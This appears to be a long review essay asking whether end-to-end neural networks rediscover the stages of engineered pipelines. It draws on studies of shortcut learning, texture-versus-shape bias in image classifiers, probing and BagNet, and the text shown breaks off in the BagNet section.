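# Do end-to-end networks skip the stages engineers would build? The evidence from shortcuts, texture, non-robust features and dataset artifacts

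## What would it mean for a network to rediscover a pipeline, and what would count against it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers used to build most systems for reading handwriting, recognising objects or analysing sentences as pipelines, in which separately designed stages each pass a defined result to the next. A stage here means an intermediate result that an engineer would compute on the way to the answer, such as an object's outline or a sentence's parse. End-to-end networks, which learn from inputs and final answers with no target for anything in between, have since displaced many of these systems. Some researchers hold that the networks come to compute the old stages anyway, which is the claim of pipeline rediscovery. Much of the evidence against it comes from networks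 that reach right answers by relying on cues no engineer planned to use, such as an animal's texture or a giveaway word in a question. How strongly this evidence counts against the claim depends on which version of the claim is meant.

### Three pipelines

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described a cheque reader that ran in several American banks and read millions of cheques a day. It first marks rectangular zones that might hold the amount. A segmenter cuts each zone into pieces of ink and lists the possible ways to group them into characters, because the boundaries between characters are uncertain in advance. A character recogniser scores every candidate against 95 printable characters and a rubbish class. A grammar of well-formed amounts removes strings that could not be sums of money, and a final search picks the reading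 with the lowest total penalty. An engineer can inspect the output of each stage.

Object recognition has no such canonical design, but the usual sketch goes from edges to an outline, then to parts such as legs and a head, and finally to a name for the object. For language, the usual stages are assigning each word a class (noun, verb), parsing the sentence, working out who did what to whom, and drawing inferences from the result.

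The features in a trained network can grow more complex and abstract from layer to layer without following the sequence of edges, outline, parts and object. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio's *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* describes the layers of a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position of an image) as extracting features of growing complexity and abstraction. That description makes it easy to see these sketches in a trained network, but it also fits many sequences that have no outline stage.

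### What end-to-end training leaves open

If the stages of a pipeline learn separately, each has its own target and its own error. Training compares the segmenter's cuts with the correct cuts, and the recogniser's labels with the correct labels. End-to-end training uses only the final error, the average discrepancy between the network's answers and the correct ones. It calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that average, then adjusts all the weights to lower it. The error has no term for intermediate results such as an outline or a parse, so two networks with the same outputs have the same error, even if only one of them finds the outline first.

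*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) argues that when designers divide a network into modules with intended roles, nothing in the training enforces those roles, and learning may arrive at a different solution. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) demonstrates cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training on semantically meaningful components. In cases like these, high accuracy from a modest dataset is a weak reason to suspect that the network solved the task some other way.

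The cheque reader sits halfway between the two approaches. LeCun and his co-workers set up its modules one by one, then trained the system further on images labelled only with the correct amount, not with the boundaries between characters. The segmenter could output only a set of possible segmentations. Because the design fixed the stages in this way, their survival through training is not evidence of rediscovery.

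The 1998 paper also contains an early attempt to drop a stage. The team swept a convolutional network across the whole string, without proposing cuts, and a later module picked the best sequence from its outputs. On artificial strings of digits, this network separated characters that touched and joined the two halves of a broken 4. On handwritten words, with no dictionary to help, it got 26% of words wrong after joint training, against 17% for the version with explicit cuts. That version also used a slightly better network, so the gap is not a clean measure of how much segmentation helps. The sweeping network often groups the parts of characters correctly, as a segmenter should, but it could do that without representing a boundary anywhere, so its outputs alone can't show whether it segments.

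### Three strengths of the claim

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) stated the idea of pipeline rediscovery plainly in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They trained a network on recordings of human driving, with the steering angle as the only target, and concluded that it had learned "internal representations of the necessary processing steps", such as detecting the outline of a road. Their evidence was a pair of pictures. In the first two layers, the activations (the numbers that a layer's units produce) showed the road's outline when the input was an unpaved road and mostly noise when it was a forest.

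This is weak evidence. A visible outline in the second of nine layers shows that information about the outline has survived that far, as it would in almost any network that had not yet discarded the image. The paper's own case for end-to-end training is that the internal components will do better if they don't have to meet criteria chosen by people, such as lane detection. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) similarly expects the network to learn the intermediate representations that are best for the task. This is in tension with the idea that the network rediscovers the engineer's pipeline, because representations that are better than the engineer's are presumably different from them.

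The claim that a network has rediscovered a pipeline is hard to test when its terms are vague. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) addresses the same problem for the claim that networks model the world, and its approach also works here. We can split the network at some layer, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), where f₁ turns the input into that layer's activations and f₂ turns the activations into the answer. We write s(x) for the correct result of the stage in question, such as the outline of the object in image x. Rediscovering a pipeline can then mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before.

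1. The network *encodes* the stages. For each stage there is a layer and a simple function g such that g(f₁(x)) equals s(x), at least for nearly all inputs, while no equally simple function recovers s(x) from the raw input.
2. The network *uses* the stages. If an experimenter changes the encoded value of s(x) inside the network, the answer changes as it would in the pipeline.
3. The network runs the stages *in the engineer's order*. Earlier stages appear in earlier layers, and changing one of them changes the stages that depend on it.

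In practice g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. The proviso about the raw input excludes cases in which the network did not compute the property itself. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of relations such as country to capital, so a probe that finds this map in a network given those counts as input has not found anything the network learned. Probes can also succeed by detecting a correlated property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe for word classes may be picking up word frequency, which correlates with them.

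A probe's success in reading information from a network's activations does not establish that the network uses that information, and a probe's partial failure does not rule use out. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid without error. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and carries a vector of activations for each, plus one summary vector from which it reads off the answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from the patches that held shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same patches, but the same replacement flipped the answer. This is one small network on synthetic images, but it is enough to show that both cases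 occur.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) later tested more directly which parts of the image the driving network uses to steer. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, they located the image regions with the strongest activations and shifted only those regions sideways. Across 200 images, the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole picture, and much less when they shifted only the background. So the steering depends on those regions, which contain lane markings, road edges and other cars. The test doesn't show whether the network turns them into anything like a lane boundary before it steers, because it changed only the input and not a stage inside the network.

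Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that the stages appeared in the expected order in a language network on average, though not for every sentence.

### The argument against, premise by premise

According to the usual counterargument, a network that performs well but relies on a cue that does not require the stage has bypassed the stage rather than rediscovered it. A cue is any property of the input that helps to predict the answer, and bypassing a stage means reaching the answer without relying on it.

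Good performance shows little more than that a network learned something, and it is not evidence that the network rediscovered a pipeline. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences but contains nothing anyone would call a model of the game.

The premise about the cue requires both that the network relies on the cue and that the cue is available without the stage. The second condition can fail. Suppose a network recognises elephants by their skin. To tell the elephant's texture from that of the wall behind it, the network might need some representation of where the elephant ends. If so, its reliance on texture would be evidence that it represents some kind of outline.

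Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion does not follow. A network that relies on a cue may lack the stage, encode it without using it, or use it alongside the cue, with the cue deciding easy inputs and the stage deciding hard ones. To refute the claim that the network encodes the stage, the argument also needs the premise that nobody can read the stage out of the activations. To refute the claim that the network uses the stage, it needs the premise that the cue accounts for all the answers, not just many of them. Partial reliance on the cue does refute the claim that the network can reach the answer only through the stage. The cheque reader does have that restriction, because nothing reaches its grammar except through the recogniser.

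Defenders of the counterargument can reply that the burden of proof lies on the other side. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. They conclude that machine learning researchers should never attribute a result to a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain it. This is sound advice about what to believe before inspecting a network, but it isn't evidence of what an inspection would find. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues also grant that networks can acquire high-level abilities.

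### Stars, moons and the taxonomy of decision rules

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass, which makes clear what kind of test can expose a cue. A decision rule is the relation between input and output that a network implements. Most possible rules fail even on the training examples. Of those that fit the training examples, some fail on new ones because they have only fitted peculiarities of the training set. The rest also pass an in-distribution test, which uses new data from the same source as the training data. Nearly all standard benchmarks are tests of this kind. The rules that pass include both shortcuts, which fail when conditions change, and the intended solution, which keeps working. Only an out-of-distribution test, on data that differ systematically from the training data, separates the two.

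Their illustration is a set of images, each containing a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel is useless, since both shapes have white pixels. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or location would all classify new images of the same kind correctly, so no in-distribution test can separate them. Randomising the size of the objects would break the counting rule, and moving them to new places would break the location rule.

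Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network on the task, one in which every unit receives input from the whole preceding layer. It did well on new images where location still matched category, but fell to chance when that link was removed. The network had learned to classify by location, which doesn't require any information about outlines. It is enough to add up the brightness of the top-right and bottom-left quarters, subtract the brightness of the other two, and answer "star" if the result is positive. Architecture affects which rule a network learns, since a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using this one.

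The fall to chance accuracy shows that shape had no useful influence on the network's answers, so the claim that the network uses shape fails for this network and these images. The network could still have encoded shape, because some hidden unit may have responded to the points of the star without affecting the output. Only a probe could show whether one did.

By its own account, the taxonomy also leaves it to the observer to judge which rule counts as intended. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that researchers still share no formal definition of a shortcut feature. Some define it as a feature that fails to generalise, others as one whose correlation with the label is not causal. These definitions can disagree about the same feature. An elephant's skin is part of the animal, so its texture doesn't seem to be a shortcut on the causal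 definition, but a network that relies on texture alone fails on a polished bronze statue of an elephant, which makes texture a shortcut on the other definition.

A shortcut is also different from a bypass. A network that added numbers by an unfamiliar but always correct procedure would bypass the school method of carrying digits, and no out-of-distribution test would reveal the bypass. Conversely, a network could compute every stage of a pipeline and still fail on new data because one stage was poor, which also happens in engineered pipelines.

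### Four findings of rising strength

Studies that appear to count against rediscovery establish quite different things. It helps to grade them by how much they rule out.

The weakest finding is that *the data permit a bypass*, meaning that some rule that skips the stage would score well. Researchers often show this with a partial-input test, in which a model must answer without part of the input, such as the question or the image. Geirhos and colleagues cite a model that answered questions about a film without access to the film. The bypass may come from a dataset artifact, a regularity created by how people made the dataset rather than by the task. In one collection of chest X-rays, a metal token identified the hospital, and the hospital's rate of pneumonia then helped to predict the diagnosis. The bypass can also come from a fact about the world, such as cows standing on grass, or from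 a non-robust feature, a pattern that does predict the label but that a change too small for people to notice can reverse. In every case the finding is about the data, and another network with access to the whole input may not use the bypass.

A stronger finding is that *the network prefers another cue in a conflict*. A cue-conflict test uses pictures in which two cues disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The standard summary is shape bias, the share of answers matching the shape among those that match either cue. Suppose a network sees 1,000 such pictures and names the shape in 200, the texture in 600 and something else in 200. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. This hypothetical network prefers texture, but it would be odd for it to name the shape 200 times if shape had no influence on it. A conflict test shows which cue has more influence, but the weaker cue may still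 affect the network's answers on ordinary pictures, where the two agree.

A finding that *the network's accuracy depends on that cue* is more directly relevant to ordinary performance. It comes from a cue-suppression test, which removes or weakens one cue and measures the loss in accuracy. If accuracy barely drops, the network can do the task without the cue, even if it prefers that cue when cues conflict. If accuracy falls to chance, nothing else the network computed was enough to do the task. This happened with a language model that judged arguments, once experimenters removed the superficial correlations from its dataset. Most results fall in between and need careful interpretation, because removing the texture from an image also makes the image unusual, and some of the loss may be due to that.

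Only the last grade, that *the network does not encode the stage at all*, contradicts the weakest form of rediscovery. It is also the hardest to show, because a probe may fail if it is too simple or aimed at the wrong layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, finds that shallow layers contribute mostly to encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly to forgetting the intended one. If that pattern is common, a probe on the final layers could miss a stage that the network had computed and then lost.

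### People, engineers and networks

Many arguments about rediscovery confuse how people do a task, how an engineer would build a system for it, and how a network does it. The cheque reader shows how the three can differ. One method in its segmenter drops lines from the top of the field. A line that hits ink slides along the contour, and when it can slide no further, it goes straight down through the ink and marks a cut. A bank clerk doesn't read that way, and the sweeping network doesn't propose cuts.

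Geirhos and colleagues base the intended solution for stars and moons on how people classify them, which is by shape, and cue-conflict tests also tend to use human answers as the point of comparison. A network that fails such a test differs from people, but it differs from the engineer's pipeline only if that pipeline would have given the human answer. An engineer could build a recogniser that tallies patches of texture, and a network that relied on texture would then have rediscovered that design.

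In one driving study, comparing the network with an engineered pipeline gives the opposite result from comparing it with human drivers. On roads without lane markings, the network of Bojarski and colleagues steered by parked cars, grass, and bushes along the verge, cues the team thought engineers would hardly have anticipated or programmed. The network therefore departs from a pipeline that begins by detecting lane markings, but the team also remarked that human drivers use the same cues.

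## Do image classifiers go by texture or by shape?

Convolutional networks are usually thought to recognize objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects, much like the stages an engineer would build. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this the shape hypothesis and contrasted it with a texture hypothesis, that an object's surface matters more to these networks than its form. Earlier studies had given the texture hypothesis some support by showing that convolutional networks could still classify pictures with no intact overall shape, and that they did badly on sketches, which have shape but almost no texture. Their experiment became the standard test of the question, and much of the later research disputes what it measured.

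### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The team defined texture as a region of an image whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as fur. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. For each of 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car and oven, they collected ten photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and three pictures of textures. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so the team used pictures of many bottles side by side as the bottle texture. They kept only pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly.

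To test for shape without texture, the team reduced the photographs to black silhouettes. The networks' accuracy fell well below that of people, and the gap was wider still for drawings of the edges alone. Some of that drop might come from how little line drawings resemble photographs, so the team wanted pictures that look like photographs but whose shape and texture suggest different objects.

They made the hybrids with style transfer, which uses the activations of another trained network. If F_ik is the activation of feature i at position k in some layer, the Gram matrix G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk measures how strongly features i and j occur together. Because it sums over all positions, it contains no information about location, so it can describe texture. The method adjusts the pixels of a picture step by step until its deeper activations match those of the cat photograph at each position, while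 its Gram matrices match those of the elephant skin. The team made five hybrids for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of them the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, and the team excluded these from the analysis.

Ten people classified the hybrids in a dark cabin. In each trial, they looked at a small square, then saw a hybrid for 200 milliseconds (the paper's main text gives 300, but the trial length in its appendix requires 200), followed by a burst of visual noise. The noise limits feedback processing in the human visual system, a kind of processing these networks lack. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons, one per category. The instructions said that no answer was right or wrong. The four networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000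 classes, and the team translated the networks' answers into the same 16 categories.

Shape bias is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three guesses was a cat. Much deeper, wider and more compact networks gave similar results, as did one trained on a different collection of photographs. When the team told ten other people to ignore the shape and click the texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

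Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture, so they don't count towards the score. The team noted that a substantial fraction of the hybrids seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

### Retraining on stylised images

Geirhos and his co-workers suspected that the networks favoured texture because texture is nearly enough to classify ImageNet pictures. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to hold the outline of an object, has the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of the pictures. To make texture useless as a guide to the class, the team repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps the overall shapes. When the same restricted network was trained and tested on it, top-five accuracy was only 10%.

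ResNet-50 did much better. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, its top five guesses included the right class for 79% of stylised pictures, compared with 16% for the standard version, and its shape bias on the hybrids rose from 22% to 81%. ResNet-50 can therefore learn to strongly prefer shape, but ordinary ImageNet training doesn't teach it to.

It is less clear what the retraining changed inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues say the retrained network learned a shape-based representation in place of a texture-based one, but they started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet because that gave better results. The retraining may have built new shape features or given more influence to existing ones. If the features already existed, the standard network had encoded a good deal about shape but used little of it when shape and texture conflicted.

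The paper also credits shape with practical benefits, such as better object detection and more resistance to noise. The evidence for this is mixed, and later measurements weaken it. The team trained one version of ResNet-50 on stylised and ordinary pictures together, then trained a copy of it further on ordinary pictures alone. This copy had the best object detection and the best ImageNet accuracy, 76.7% against 76.1% for the standard network. Yet *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts its shape bias on the original hybrids at 23%, almost the same as the standard network's. On a set of 15 common image corruptions, the version trained only on stylised pictures did slightly worse than the standard network, despite a shape bias of 81%. The version with mixed training did best, and the 2026 paper puts its shape bias at 37%. Adding stylised pictures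 to the training helped, but a preference for shape does not explain the benefit well.

### Objections to the hybrids and the icons

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiment's design pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape.

They first object that the "textures" contain shapes. A boat in the texture of chairs contains the contours of chairs as well as their colours, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to small shapes. The original definition allowed for this, since it counted a crowd of bottles as a texture although each bottle has a shape. Kim and colleagues found further signs that the hybrids did not fully separate shape from texture. They compared how well networks recognise each category in the hybrids with how well they recognise it from pure silhouettes and pure edges.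 Recognition of a hybrid's shape correlated mainly with recognition from edges and hardly at all with recognition from silhouettes, while recognition of its texture also correlated somewhat with recognition of shapes.

The texture also covers the whole picture. In an image of an aeroplane with the texture of clocks, clocks fill the sky too, while the aeroplane's shape appears only once. A network that pools local evidence across positions therefore receives far more evidence for the clock. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested this by masking the background texture so that only the object kept it. This moved the scores of ordinary networks towards shape by about as much as stylised training does on the original hybrids. The masking did not change the networks, so that part of the original score measures how much of the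 picture the texture fills. The 2018 paper included a control with textures cut to the outline of an object and placed on white. The networks' preference for texture was less pronounced on these pictures, though the team found them harder to interpret.

Burgert and his co-workers suggest that the response icons, which were small silhouettes, may have contributed to the human preference for shape, because a person unsure what to report could match the outline in the picture with the outline on the button. This is plausible, but nobody in these studies repeated the original test with words in place of icons, so the size of the effect is unknown. A better-supported explanation is that people found the textures hard to identify. When Kim and her co-workers asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of each hybrid, the participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the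 texture 42%. Some of the human preference for shape must come from the textures being harder to identify than the shapes.

Burgert and his co-workers also argue that a conflict test is the wrong way to measure what a network depends on, since the network may follow a cue in a conflict only because that cue is conspicuous.

### Taking one cue away at a time

For their own cue-suppression test, Burgert and colleagues chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories. Twenty people classified them, with an exposure of a fifth of a second as before, but they chose from an alphabetical grid of words and could also answer "not clear". Each photograph existed in five versions, and each person met only one of them:

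- the original;
- nine square tiles in random order, which breaks up the object's overall outline but leaves sizeable parts whole;
- 36 smaller tiles in random order, which breaks up the parts as well;
- a smoothed version, from a filter that removes fine surface detail but tends to preserve edges;
- a greyscale version.

The table shows the accuracy that remains in each case, as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. The standard and modern ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the modern one was trained for longer, on images altered in more varied ways. CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images with their captions.

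| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, modern | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tiles shuffled (overall shape) | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| 36 tiles shuffled (local shape) | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Surface smoothed (texture) | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Colour removed | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 loses nearly three quarters of its accuracy when an image is cut into 36 tiles and shuffled, but only a fifth when the surface is smoothed. If the network went by texture alone, shuffling would do little harm, because each tile still contains its patch of fur or metal. Burgert and his co-workers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the original experiment may have made this look like a reliance on texture.

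The result rules out a network that tallies small patches of texture and uses nothing else. But it doesn't show that shape matters more than texture, because the two treatments differ in strength. Burgert and his co-workers measured texture by fine detail and shape by edge structure. By those measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but smoothing looks like the milder treatment. The team also says that smoothing can leave some texture visible.

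Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. To measure their effect, the team laid the seams of a shuffled picture over the intact original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on the pictures with seams alone and 7% on the fully shuffled ones. So scrambling removes most of the accuracy that remains after the seams are added, but the seams alone also do substantial harm. They affect ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, much less. It scored 91% with the seams alone and 35% after shuffling.

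The choice of photographs also affects the results. Most were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they were easy for such networks and probably contained several cues that were each enough to identify the object. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a network must tell many similar breeds and species apart, smoothing the surface left 62% of the accuracy on average, rather than 80%, and local shuffling left 24%. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, which people would probably also describe by their surface.

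The nine-tile row of the table is the most relevant to the engineer's pipeline. Cutting a picture into nine pieces and rearranging them leaves little for an outline stage to use, yet the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy and the modern one 94%. The local shapes that Burgert and his co-workers found important are parts of objects and pieces of contour, which a network can depend on without tracing the whole object. But people kept 96.5% of their accuracy on the same pictures, so this result doesn't show that networks skip an outline that people need.

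The gap between ResNet-50 with the old training and ResNet-50 with the new is much larger under local shuffling than under smoothing. The team reads this as evidence that heavy dependence on local shape comes from training rather than architecture. They caution that modern training often covers up or replaces parts of the images, which resembles the shuffling test, so the modern network may simply have been trained on similar changes. Some networks with modern training, such as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, still kept less than a quarter of their accuracy on the shuffling test. The team counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above one half. Accepting the most probable category instead raised the standard ResNet-50's result from 28% to 36%.

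#### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and his co-workers ran the same kind of test on networks trained from scratch for other fields, using five medical and five satellite datasets. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets; the exception was a set of chest X-rays, which had no colour. Smoothing out texture greatly reduced performance on all the satellite datasets, more than it did for everyday photographs, and the satellite networks depended less on local shape. Starting from ImageNet weights shifted them somewhat towards shape, but the overall pattern held.

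In these results, the same architecture came to depend on different cues in different domains, so it is hard to say that convolutional networks have a general bias towards texture or shape. An engineer building a land-use classifier by hand would probably choose texture too, measuring surface patterns and colours, because farmland has no characteristic outline. Colour is similarly useful in dermatology and the study of tissue samples.

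### What a ratio hides

Kim and her co-workers accept much of the case against the hybrids, but their main criticism is of the score. Suppose one network identifies the shape in 8% of hybrids and the texture in 2%, while another identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Because the score is a ratio, both have a shape bias of 80%, even though the first network can identify almost none of the shapes or textures. Similarly, a network's shape bias can rise because it has become better with shapes or worse with textures.

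In an extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input had a shape bias of 74% on the hybrids, compared with 22% for the standard version. But by the measure that Kim and her co-workers propose, it was less sensitive than the standard version to both shape and texture.

Restricting the answers to 16 categories is a further problem. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and rabbits are not among the 16, the test records "cat". Under this restriction, the average convolutional network in the study picked the right shape in 20% of hybrids and the right texture in 30%. With all 1,000 classes available, it picked the right shape in 4% and the right texture in 21%, so it recognised neither cue in most hybrids.

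The replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, tests each cue by itself. Its 6,000 pictures cover 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. To make a shape picture, the team separates the object from its background with a segmentation program, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, the team cuts patches from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearranges them until no larger structure is left.

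The score uses the network's full ranking of the 1,000 classes. Sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r_i over the pictures, where r_i is the rank of the right class for that cue in picture i. For instance, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. A network can score high on both shape and texture, or low on both.

People find the new pictures much easier to recognize. Sixty-six people named the category correctly for 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for agreement at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the old hybrids.

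On these pictures the standard ResNet-50 shows no texture bias at all. Its sensitivity is 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture. Other convolutional networks fall on either side:

| Network | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture | Shape bias on the old hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29% |
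| InceptionV3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 50% |

The last column comes from a new run of the old test, and the scores for AlexNet and VGG-16 are well below those of 2018. The network restricted to 9 × 9 patches scores 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as it should, because a network built that way can't use an outline. ResNet-152 is more sensitive to shape than to texture when each cue appears alone, yet it follows the texture in about seven out of ten decided conflicts. The old hybrids may give texture the advantage, or the network may be able to recognise shapes but rely on texture when the two disagree. The data fit either explanation, and probably both are partly true.

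REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape and texture pictures come from different categories, so it compares, for example, how well a network recognises clocks by their outlines with how well it recognises strawberries by their surfaces. The team chose categories for which one cue is decisive. This makes the pictures clear but tells us little about ordinary dogs or chairs, for which both cues matter. The team also validated the test partly by checking whether it gave the results they expected. They compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and counted it in the test's favour that four families of training methods expected to promote the use of shape raised the shape score. When they added categories without a distinctive shape or texture, those effects were no longer statistically significant.

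Kim et al. apply the same standard to Burgert et al.'s suppression test, which does badly. It registers no significant change for two of the four families and doesn't show the expected shift for the networks trained to prefer shape. Kim et al. also object that the test takes too little account of fine-grained texture and still depends on a ratio. The first objection is fair, and Burgert et al. concede most of it. The objection to the ratio seems weaker, because the test divides a network's accuracy by its own accuracy on intact pictures and reports each cue separately. A network that was poor with both cues therefore couldn't be mistaken for one that was good with both. Both groups conclude that an ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't classify mainly by texture.

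### Large vision and vision-language models

Most of the networks so far are small by current standards. For larger ones the tests disagree more sharply.

CLIP came closer to people than any other network on the suppression test, with nearly the same losses in every row. Burgert and his colleagues suggest that learning from captions favours a picture's meaning over its surface detail. In a small experiment consistent with this, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language guidance during training moved image networks from texture towards shape on a new set of hybrids.

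Kim and her co-workers tested three sizes of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and models from the DINOv2 family, which learn from images without labels. On REFINED-BIAS, they all had a statistically significant preference for shape. On the old hybrids, two of the three OpenCLIP models had no significant preference. CMT-B, a mid-sized network that combines convolutions with a transformer, was more sensitive to shape (0.89) than to texture (0.62) on REFINED-BIAS, but it favored texture on the hybrids, where its shape bias was only 30%.

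In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) still use the original hybrids and interpret the results in the traditional way. They report that neural networks typically have a shape bias of 20% to 40%, against about 96% for adults and 90% for four-year-olds. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that started out blurred, faint and nearly colourless and gradually became normal, to imitate an infant's developing vision. Its shape bias reached 90% or more, higher than every other model they compared, including large vision-language models.

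They also report a test that doesn't depend on style transfer. It uses pictures of natural scenes arranged to form a larger shape, which people notice easily. A model scores when it names the shape and not the scene. Even when told to look for the shape, Gemini 2.0 Flash found it in 21% of the pictures, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%. The ResNet-50 with the infant-like training found it in 36%. The three large models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since been replaced by newer systems. The task is also unusual, since a model can recognise ordinary objects well by their shape and still miss a larger shape formed by a village scene.

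On the same test, a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet found the hidden shape in only 14% of cases, although it is among the most shape-biased networks by the original score. When Lu and colleagues mapped its activations, the pictures clustered by scene, not by shape. They conclude that a high score on the hybrids does not necessarily mean that a network integrates a shape as a whole. A network might get such a score from fragments of contour that survive the style transfer.

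### What the tests establish about the outline stage

The success of the network restricted to tiny patches shows that the ImageNet data allow a high score without outlines. The hybrids show that several standard networks choose the texture's class more often than the shape's when the two conflict, which is the second of the four grades. That result still holds for the hybrids as they were made, but part of it comes from texture in the background, and on most of those pictures the average network chose neither the texture's class nor the shape's when all its classes were available. The result is not a good estimate of what the same networks depend on when they classify a photograph.

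The suppression test reaches the third grade because it measures what accuracy depends on. For everyday photographs, it counts against the idea that networks rely only on texture. Smoothing the surface lowers a standard ResNet-50's accuracy somewhat, so texture contributes, but scrambling the parts lowers it much more. For satellite images, smoothing causes a large loss of accuracy, which supports the texture hypothesis. These results don't show that a network depends on an object's full outline, since much of its accuracy remains when nine tiles of the image are shuffled.

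REFINED-BIAS doesn't fit neatly into the scale, since it tests what a network can do with one cue alone. Its results do count against the idea that ordinary convolutional networks make no use of shape. But the segmentation program separates the object from its background and draws its contours before the network receives the picture, which is what the early stages do in the engineer's pipeline. A ResNet-50 that recognises an hourglass from a clean white outline can evidently use an outline it is given, but it may or may not produce one from a photograph.

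None of these tests can show the fourth grade, the absence of the stage, because they cover only the network's inputs and outputs.

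## Do image classifiers put parts together into a whole object?

After an engineer's pipeline finds legs, a trunk and a head, it must still check that they are arranged like an elephant's. A network could skip this check, because ordinary photographs seldom show an elephant's parts in the wrong places. Researchers built a network that cannot use the arrangement of parts to find out how accurate it could be without this check.

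### Averaging over small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. The 1 × 1 filters don't combine neighbouring positions, so each unit in the last layer depends only on a small square patch of the picture. The network restricted to 9 × 9 patches in the texture experiments is the smallest version of BagNet. A linear classifier converts each patch's features into a score for every class. BagNet then averages each class's scores over all the patches and picks the class with the highest average.

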